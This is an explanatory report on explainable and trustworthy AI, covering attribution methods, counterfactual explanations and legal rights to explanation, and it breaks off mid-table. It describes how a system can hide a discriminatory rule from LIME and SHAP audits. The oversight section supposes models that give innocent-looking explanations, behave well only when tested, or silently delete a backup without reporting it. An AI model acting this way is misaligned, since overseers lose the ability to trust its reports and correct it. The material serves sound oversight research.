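# Explainable and trustworthy AI: methods, open challenges and use in overseeing advanced systems

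## What explainable and trustworthy AI mean

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to show people why an AI system gives the answers it does. Trustworthy AI is a wider effort by researchers, companies and governments to build systems that people have good reason to rely on. It includes explanation, along with fairness, robustness, privacy and being open about uncertainty. Researchers in both areas started with systems that score, sort or diagnose, and now also have to deal with general-purpose models that write software and act for long stretches with little supervision.

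### A refused loan

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, recounts that when he asked why, the company first replied that it owed him no justification, and then that a scoring service had rated him by statistical methods. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman needed more than a year to establish how the lender had reached its decision. The man had no record of missed payments, and nobody had looked at his income. The system had scored him on factors such as his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, awarding points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would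 have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A tribunal banned the practice in 2018 and backed the ban with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

An applicant in this position wants to know what counted against him, whether he can change it and whether he has grounds to contest it. In a case about the same lender, Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered the company to tell a complainant what logic its automated decisions followed and what part that logic played in the refusal, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). A copy of the source code would not be enough, and the EU's highest court has taken the same view of the law, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*.

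The lender's engineer, by contrast, wants to know whether the model has learned what she built it to learn, and how it will treat applicants unlike those in her data. One image classifier from the 2010s recognized horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse photographs. It scored well, and the problem was found only when someone examined which parts of the image it was using. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explanation for language models, suggests that a developer looking for a fault may need contrasts between cases and scores showing how much each part of the input affected the output, while a patient using a diagnostic chatbot may find an analogy more helpful.

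A regulator cares more about a system's decision rule than about any single refusal of credit. The US national bank supervisor, the OCC (2026), gives its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The framework focuses on what a system is permitted to be used for, what happens if it fails, who is accountable for it, and whether evidence from testing, documentation and audit shows that the controls still work. An explanation can satisfy an applicant without addressing any of these points.

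### Why some models are hard to read

Svea Ekonomi's scoring was opaque to the applicant because the company did not show it to him. AlgorithmWatch described it as working much like a table of points, which anyone who saw it could have followed. A neural network is hard to understand even for the people who built it and can see every number in it.

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero. In symbols, a layer turns its input *x* into *a* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of offsets. The list *a* is the layer's activation, and it becomes the input of the next layer. Here is an invented credit model with two input variables, income and debt, both in units of 10,000 euros, and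 one layer of two units:

- *a*₁ = max(0, 0.5 × income − debt + 1)
- *a*₂ = max(0, 2 × debt − income)
- score = 2*a*₁ − 1.5*a*₂, and the bank lends if the score is above zero.

An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 produces the activation (0.5, 1) and a score of −0.5, so the bank refuses. Raising the income to 4 increases the score to 2, and raising it to 5 increases the score to 3. The first extra unit of income adds 2.5 points and the second adds 1, so even in this toy example there is no single answer to how much income counts.

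Nobody chooses the weights in a real network or writes rules for it. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known outcomes and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained network may have billions of weights, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model first on a very large amount of text and then on feedback about its answers. Many current models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

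An AI agent is what results when software lets such a model act. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from three US agencies for standards and security, defines agents as systems that interact with an environment, take in information and carry out actions on their own toward a given goal. They typically combine at least one generative model with software that equips it with tools, and some consist of several sub-agents working together. ("Super intelligence" is official US usage for what the government used to call AI; the OCC traces the change to an executive order of October 2026.)

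### The terms

A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The same model can be a black box to one group and clear to another. The critical position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models whose computations their own developers cannot follow, models whose scientific basis experts in the subject cannot understand, and models that make no everyday sense to their users.

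One response is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose workings a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a points table like the Finnish one. The other is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an introduction on the OECD's AI policy site, advises choosing interpretable models whenever possible and keeping post hoc methods for complex models. An interpretable model can still be unfair, as the Finnish case shows.

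A post hoc explanation may not be true of the model it describes, a problem that hardly arises with a readable model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, while plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Suppose Svea Ekonomi had told the man that his income was too low. He might well have believed it, since lenders do refuse people for that reason, but it would have been false, because the system never looked at his income. The real reason, that he spoke Finnish and not Swedish, sounds much less likely. Herrera separately considers truthfulness, which is agreement with facts outside the model. A faithful explanation can still be untruthful, since it will repeat any false assumption the model relies on.

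Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that a post hoc explanation of a black box can never be known to be completely faithful. If it fully matched the model, people could read it instead of the model, and there would be no black box left to explain. This argument applies to explanations of the whole model, but a partial explanation can still be exact. For example, "At an income of 3 and a debt of 2, one more unit of income adds 2.5 points" is true of the toy network above, though far from a complete description of it. The practical risk is that people read such a statement as covering more than it does.

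Writers use "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently, and some treat them as synonyms. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, ties explainability to "how" a system reached a decision, or its mechanism, and interpretability to "why", or the meaning of the output for the user. Afroogh and colleagues nearly reverse this. They use interpretation for the attempt to find out how a model works inside, and explanation for the attempt to make its decisions understandable to users. Readers of a paper or regulation have to check which sense its author intends.

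### From expert systems to language models

Explaining early AI systems required less research. The expert systems of the 1970s ran on rules that people wrote, and MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could report which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Systems that learned from data were harder to explain, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks.

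The work became a named field after 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its explainable AI program. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the program made post hoc methods mainstream and left inherently interpretable models as an afterthought. Tools that spread in those years include LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behavior around one decision; SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the input variables; and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that mattered to the output. All of them work on a finished model without retraining it, which made them easy to adopt.

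Afroogh and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Robert Hoffman of 34 systems published from 2019 to 2021. The review sorted the systems' explanations into seven categories, ranging from surface features of the input to interactive exchanges in which the user probes the system. Interactive explanations did the most to help people make sense of a system, but they were also the rarest. The review does not cover the current generation of language models, so it is evidence only about the field's first wave.

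Getting any reason for a credit score was difficult, but a language model will give a fluent, plausible reason for anything on request. Herrera points out that an answer in ordinary language still does not explain how the model arrived at it. Older explanation methods are also hard to apply to language models. According to *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, minor changes to a prompt can alter the output a great deal, which makes stable explanations hard to produce, and running the methods on models with billions of weights takes a lot of computing power.

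### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property the system has or lacks regardless of how anyone feels about it. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance, which is practical dependence on something because it performs consistently, whether or not the user understands how it works. Most airline passengers rely on jet engines in this way.

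The distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters because explanations affect trust directly, but improve trustworthiness only when someone uses them to find and fix a fault. According to Afroogh and colleagues, DARPA's program made users' trust its central objective. *What explainable AI is, why it matters* cites as a benefit of explanation that people who understand a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations, though this helps only when the recommendations are right.

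Public bodies have tried to specify what makes AI trustworthy. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group the Commission set up, call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements. NIST's framework lists seven characteristics, which overlap heavily with those requirements.

| European Commission requirement | Nearest NIST characteristic |
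|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None of its own; human intervention comes up under "safe" |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency, including explanation | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
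| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and warns that the characteristics can conflict. An organization may have to give up some accuracy for interpretability, or some interpretability for privacy, and the framework offers no formula for such choices. NIST also notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is. The best short argument for explanation is that it provides a way to check whether a system has the other properties.

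The American list is about to change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House told the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment in December.

### What an overseer needs from an explanation

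Oversight means that people, or tools acting for them, find out what an AI system is doing and correct it. For the most capable agents, this includes dealing with what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. People investigating such an incident have less to work with than the Finnish ombudsman, who had a fixed scoring system, a short list of input variables and a law naming the grounds to check. They therefore have five needs, and the rest of this report judges each method against them.

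1. The explanation is faithful. An overseer who acts on a plausible but false account will repair the wrong thing, or will leave a dangerous system running.

2. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. The ombudsman could start from gender and language because discrimination law names them. No statute lists the ways in which a general-purpose agent can go wrong, and a method that only answers the questions people put to it will miss whatever they failed to imagine.

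3. It works at the model's full size and over long agent runs. A person can check the two-unit credit model by hand. An overseer may face billions of weights and a record of thousands of actions by several sub-agents, where each step looks harmless and the trouble lies in the sequence.

4. It stays reliable when training pushes against it, or when the model recognizes a test. A points table does not change because an inspector is reading it. If developers reward a model for explanations that look innocent, training may teach it to give innocent-looking explanations and leave its conduct as it was. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

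5. It helps even when the overseer cannot check the answer. The tribunal could compare the man's score with his clean payment record. Someone supervising a system that outperforms every available expert has no such record to hold against its output, and an explanation that is useful only to people who already know the right answer gives that person nothing to go on.

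## Explaining a decision by its inputs

The refused Finnish applicant first wanted to know what had counted against him. Input attribution, the most common kind of post hoc explanation, gives every input variable a score for how much it contributed to the output. These scores are hard to assign because a neural network combines its inputs instead of adding them up, and a joint effect can be divided among the variables that produced it in more than one defensible way.

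### LIME

LIME needs nothing from a model except answers to queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the input. For a text, delete random words; for an image, gray out random patches; for a table of numbers, add random noise.
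2. Run the black-box model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few variables. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimizes

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), with *L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

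where *f* is the black-box model, *z* runs over the altered copies, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than ten words. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows.

The user has to choose the width σ, and the choice can change the explanation. In the invented credit model from the previous section, the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 gains 2.5 points from one more unit of income but only 1 from the next. A narrow σ therefore gives an income coefficient near 2.5, and a wide one gives a lower coefficient. Random sampling adds uncertainty too, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out, because LIME uses only the copies it happened to draw.

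LIME has still exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On religious and atheist websites, which have no such headers, the same kind of classifier got only 57% right. Nobody had to suspect the headers beforehand, which helps an overseer who does not know what to look for. But a person still had to recognize that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

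A LIME explanation can only include the pieces of the input that LIME switches on and off. For a photograph, these pieces are patches of the image, so if a model labels the photograph "retro" because of its overall sepia tint, a list of patches won't show that the tint was the reason.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players when they win more together than they would separately. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join.

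Suppose a credit model scores an applicant 0.30 when given neither income nor debt, 0.50 when given only income, 0.40 when given only debt, and 0.80 when given both.

| Order of joining | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two averages sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.30 and 0.80. On its own, income adds 0.20 and debt adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the model has both, and Shapley's rule splits it equally between them.

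For *n* input variables, the score of variable *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other variables. *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only the variables in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those variables come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They proved that among explanations that add up one score per variable, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores plus a base value equal the output, an absent variable scores zero, and a variable's score never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes more. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, but Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make its regression return Shapley values. They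 called this version Kernel SHAP.

The proof leaves open what it means for a model to "know only income". A trained network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people and averages the results. It could draw debts only from people with the applicant's income, or from everybody. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the first way but, to make the computation manageable, usually approximate it the second way, which treats the variables as independent. The second way can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The two can give quite different scores, so the theorem singles out one answer only after somebody has chosen between them.

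The other difficulty is the amount of computation, because *n* variables have 2ⁿ subsets: four for two variables, about a million for twenty, and a number with more than three thousand digits for a small image of 100 by 100 pixels. In practice, programs sample some of the subsets and estimate the rest. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) distinguishes these general-purpose estimates from shortcuts that exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. The simplest shortcut is for a weighted sum of independent variables, where the score is φᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − the average of *x*ᵢ). For deep networks, Deep SHAP computes scores for small components and passes them backward through the layers, which introduces further approximation.

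### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone with access to the network itself, not just its answers, can compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input variable changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every variable. When the input is an image, the gradients can be drawn over it as a heat map, called a saliency map. For the credit applicant above, the gradient is 2.5 for income and −5 for debt.

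Gradients can miss an input's contribution where a model's output has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to start from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real input *x*, and add up the gradients along the way:

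IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores have a property called completeness, meaning that they sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough, however many pixels there are.

In the credit model, an input's score depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with a person who has no income and no debt, the refused applicant's income scores +7.5 and his debt −10. Compared with a successful applicant who has an income of 5 and the same debt of 2, his income scores −3.5 and his debt zero. Both accounts are complete and exact, but the first attributes the refusal to his debt and the second to his low income. Similarly, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even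 if the model responded to its blackness.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to the input of 1, because it stays the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because neither raises the output above zero on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective".

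### Important to the model, uninformative about the world

Suppose a device takes two measurements of a patient. The first, *x*₁, is the signal of a disease plus some noise, and the second, *x*₂, is the same noise alone. The best possible model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which cancels the noise and recovers the signal. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then *x*₁ is 4, *x*₂ is 3 and the model outputs 1. If both measurements average zero across patients, SHAP gives *x*₁ a score of 4 and *x*₂ a score of −3, even though *x*₂ on its own carries no information about the disease.

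Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) used algebra to show that the popular methods LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score in a slightly more general version of this problem. Looking only at the top-ranked variables does not help, because the model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative variable.

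*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading, and an attribution method then lists age as important. A doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that age is a risk factor.

The scores are true of the model, which does use age and would do worse without it, but a feature the model uses is not necessarily linked to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues argue that most intended uses of attribution, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding causes, depend on assuming that link. Their example of a hiring model should concern regulators, because a high score for sex can have two nearly opposite meanings. The model may be penalizing women, or it may be removing the effect of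 sex from another variable, and a regulator cannot tell which from the score.

Some methods do give the suppressor zero in these examples. One, called Pattern, measures how each variable varies with the model's output across the training data. All the successful methods Wilming and colleagues found use statistics of the training data, which an outside overseer may not have. It is unclear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which found the same fault in simulations, states that the effect is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields.

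### What the scores cannot tell anyone

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score for income from SHAP or integrated gradients does not, in general, imply that a higher income would help, though people often read it that way.

An input can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the score. Suppose a model uses only income and gives a score of 0.2 at the baseline of 20,000 euros. The score rises to 0.9 at 50,000, then falls to 0.7 at 60,000. For an applicant earning 60,000, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference from the baseline score, 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5. But the score is still falling around 60,000, so a raise would lower it. The applicant wants to know about this local effect, which the attribution doesn't show because it measures the total change between 20,000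 and 60,000.

The theorem generalizes this to any method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its variables, each variable's score depends only on its own function. For any two ways a model's output might respond to a small change in a variable, such as rising and falling, there are models of both kinds with identical scores. This holds if the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks are, and the baseline extends beyond the immediate neighborhood of the input. A person who sees only the scores therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss at telling the two kinds apart.

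This describes the worst case, and trained networks might do better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores revealed which direction of change in a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that single-variable scores fail even on very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together.

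An overseer who wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis can change the watermark and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is better than a SHAP chart for testing a specific suspicion, but it doesn't help an overseer who has not thought of the watermark.

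### Hiding a rule from the explanation

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by testing it on altered inputs, which often look odd. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to build models that discriminate but whose explanations don't reveal it.

They began with a deliberately racist classifier for 6,172 defendants in Florida, which labeled people high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise. They then trained a second classifier to tell real defendants' records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP generates. If a record looked real, the finished system applied the racist rule. Otherwise, it applied a harmless rule based on a made-up variable unrelated to race.

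LIME then ranked the made-up variable first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, although the system still sorted real defendants purely by race. SHAP was slightly harder to fool. The attack moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless rule used two made-up variables. The system built to fool SHAP also matched the racist rule on only 91% of defendants, because it sometimes misclassified a real record as an altered one. Similar attacks worked on data about crime in US communities and on German credit data, where the hidden variable was gender.

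The attack depends on telling real inputs from altered ones, so more realistic copies would weaken it, and later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) has looked for defenses. An auditor who could only send queries, as is often the case for outsiders, would have approved the system, although reading the code would have revealed the switch immediately. In the most capable models, any such switch would be spread across billions of weights rather than written in a line of code that an inspector could read. These models may also detect when they are being tested.

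### Different methods, different reasons

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, so even an honest user has to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where one method showed that bankruptcy had pushed the model toward refusing, and another showed that it had pushed the model away from refusing.

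The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, on four datasets. They measured how far each pair agreed on which input variables ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. On the Florida defendants, with only seven variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse on German credit data, which has twenty variables, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But integrated gradients and a smoothed version of plain gradients, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

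Two methods can give conflicting scores and both be right, because they can answer different questions, as in the example of the smaller of two numbers. But few users seem to choose a method by the question it answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as a favorite method, or admitted they had no way to decide. A company that has to justify a decision could run all six methods and publish the explanation that looks best.

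### Language models

Unlike a credit model, a language model does not have a single output or a fixed list of inputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the difficulties this causes. An analyst has to choose whether to explain the probability of one token (a word or word fragment), of the whole answer, or of the answer being correct. They also have to choose whether to score tokens, sentences, documents or the developer's standing instructions. If the prompt includes worked examples, a particular example may have contributed to the output.

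Researchers first applied the old methods directly to text. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a version of LIME that highlights the words that led a model to label a news story fake, and a version of SHAP for the sentiment of tweets. Both explain a model that picks a label, a task much closer to credit scoring than to conversation. As with the earlier uses of these methods, it is still unclear what should replace a removed word.

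Newer methods target models that write text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, which measure how gradients change. It takes about 1.2 seconds on an input of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Cutting the text into overlapping windows nearly halves the time but lowers the method's score on a deletion test from 0.58 to 0.54. That loss is modest, but using windows is risky when an instruction on the first page governs something many pages later.

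For long contexts, it makes more sense to score passages. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measures how much each paragraph of a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, influenced an answer. It traces this influence through the network's internal parts, using a technique explained in a later section. In every case, a paragraph's share of the influence was higher when the user's question concerned that paragraph than when the question was neutral. An overseer could use these scores to see whether a model was drawing on its safety instructions when it answered. The result shows that the scores move in the right direction, but only rerunning the model without the paragraph can show whether its answer would have been different.

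When a model reasons before answering, much of what shapes its answer is text it wrote itself. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that most methods link the answer directly to the prompt and ignore the text in between. Their method scores how much each new piece of text depends on the prompt and on every earlier piece, then traces these dependencies back to the prompt. Suppose an answer depends 0.9 on a line of reasoning and 0.1 on sentence A of the prompt, and the line of reasoning depends 0.7 on sentence B and 0.3 on A. Sentence B then gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and A gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Scoring only the direct link from prompt to answer would have missed B. Across several models and datasets, the method made attributions more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%.

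These chains are much longer for agents. Suppose an agent has been maintaining a company's servers for two days and deletes a backup at step 2,900. Token scores for the delete command would probably be highest for the file's name and a line in the agent's notes about clearing out old copies. The agent wrote that line at step 1,200, after reading an email that its software has since condensed into a summary. To trace the deletion back to the email, an investigator would have to repeat the attribution at every link, across files, tool results and messages from other agents, and the errors would compound. If each link preserved nine tenths of the true influence, ten links would preserve about a third.

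Even a perfect chain would show only which texts the command depended on, not whether the agent misunderstood the email or used it as a pretext, since the same words could score highly either way. If the agent never told anyone that the backup was gone, there is no output to trace back to its inputs, so the investigator would have to think of the missing sentence before asking why the agent did not write it.

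## Explaining by counterfactuals and by training data

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, the Finnish applicant would have got his loan if he had been a woman. This explanation does not score any variable, but it told him what had gone wrong and whether he had grounds to complain. SHAP and integrated gradients do not reliably supply such explanations. Another group of methods applies counterfactuals to the training data, examining whether the output would have been different if a particular example had been left out.

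### The smallest change that flips a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for counterfactuals into an optimization problem. Where training adjusts the weights, their method holds them fixed and adjusts the input:

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *x*′ the altered data, *f* the model and *y*′ the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalizes missing that output, and the second penalizes straying from the real data. A program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest

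*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median on variable *k*. A change therefore counts as small if people often differ by that much. Adding up plain differences and not their squares tends to leave most variables untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

In the invented credit model, the applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and a debt of 20,000 scores −0.5, and the bank lends to applicants who score above zero. Each change below raises his score to exactly zero, so changing the amount by one more euro would get him the loan.

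| Change | Distance if MAD is 10,000 for income and 4,000 for debt | Distance if MAD is 10,000 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Debt down by 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Income up by 1,000 and debt down by 500 | 0.225 | 0.15 |

All three statements are true, and the two changes can be combined in endless other ways. Whether the "closest" counterfactual changes income or debt depends on how much debts vary in the lender's data. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. A lender that gives only one can choose the one least likely to cause trouble.

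Anyone who can query a model, whatever its size, can check a counterfactual by running the altered input. This makes a counterfactual easier to verify than a SHAP chart. However, it describes the model only at the original and altered inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that an applicant who goes beyond the suggested change will also succeed.

### Impossible changes and bad advice

The search doesn't account for which attributes a person can change, or even which values are possible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned races of 0.3, 0.9 and −1. When they forced race to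 be 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

The MAD distance removed the absurd grades but left a more disturbing result. One Black student would have received an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. The student cannot change their race, but the result is evidence that the network treated them differently because of it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on.

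Researchers define recourse as what a person can do to get a different decision. One way to provide it is to prevent the search for counterfactuals from changing race, sex or age, but this restriction would also hide discrimination. People who want to contest a decision therefore need different counterfactuals from people who want to reverse it. Svea Ekonomi's system also scored applicants on where they lived, so a restricted search might have shown the Finnish man that he could get a different decision by moving house. That answer would have been true and usable, but it would have given him no reason to go to the ombudsman.

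Even a feasible change may not help, because the formula treats the variables as independent, while in practice changing one can change another. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 2,000 euros more, the change listed in the first row of the table, but borrows 1,500 euros for a car to get there. His score falls from −0.5 to −0.75. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time he reapplies. A change can also flip the model's output without affecting the outcome it is meant to predict. If the applicant replaced a debt with an informal loan from his brother, the model would approve him, but he would be no better able to repay.

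Wachter and colleagues knew that they had left causes out, but they argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to the public, and that counterfactuals without them still help people find errors in their records. This is a good defense for someone whose file lists a debt he never had, but a much weaker one for someone using the answer to plan the next two years.

### The right to an explanation

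Counterfactual explanations came out of a legal dispute. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this created no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. They proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could provide anyway, without revealing trade secrets or teaching customers how a neural network works.

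The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since found that the right exists. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. In February 2025 the court ruled that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the court's press release, it could also be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

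That is nearly a counterfactual, but the court offered it as one suitable means of meeting the duty, and a counterfactual alone may not be enough. For example, "With 1,000 euros less debt you would have got the loan" leaves out that the model also used income. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer sees.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this reasoning in October 2026 to four people who had asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if the score really decided whether a business would deal with the person, the bureau must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. SCHUFA formally won the appeals, and a lower court in Dresden now has to examine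 each score again. The judges want an explanation closer to the points table of the Finnish case than to a counterfactual.

Three EU laws now contain some form of the right:

| Law | Decisions covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
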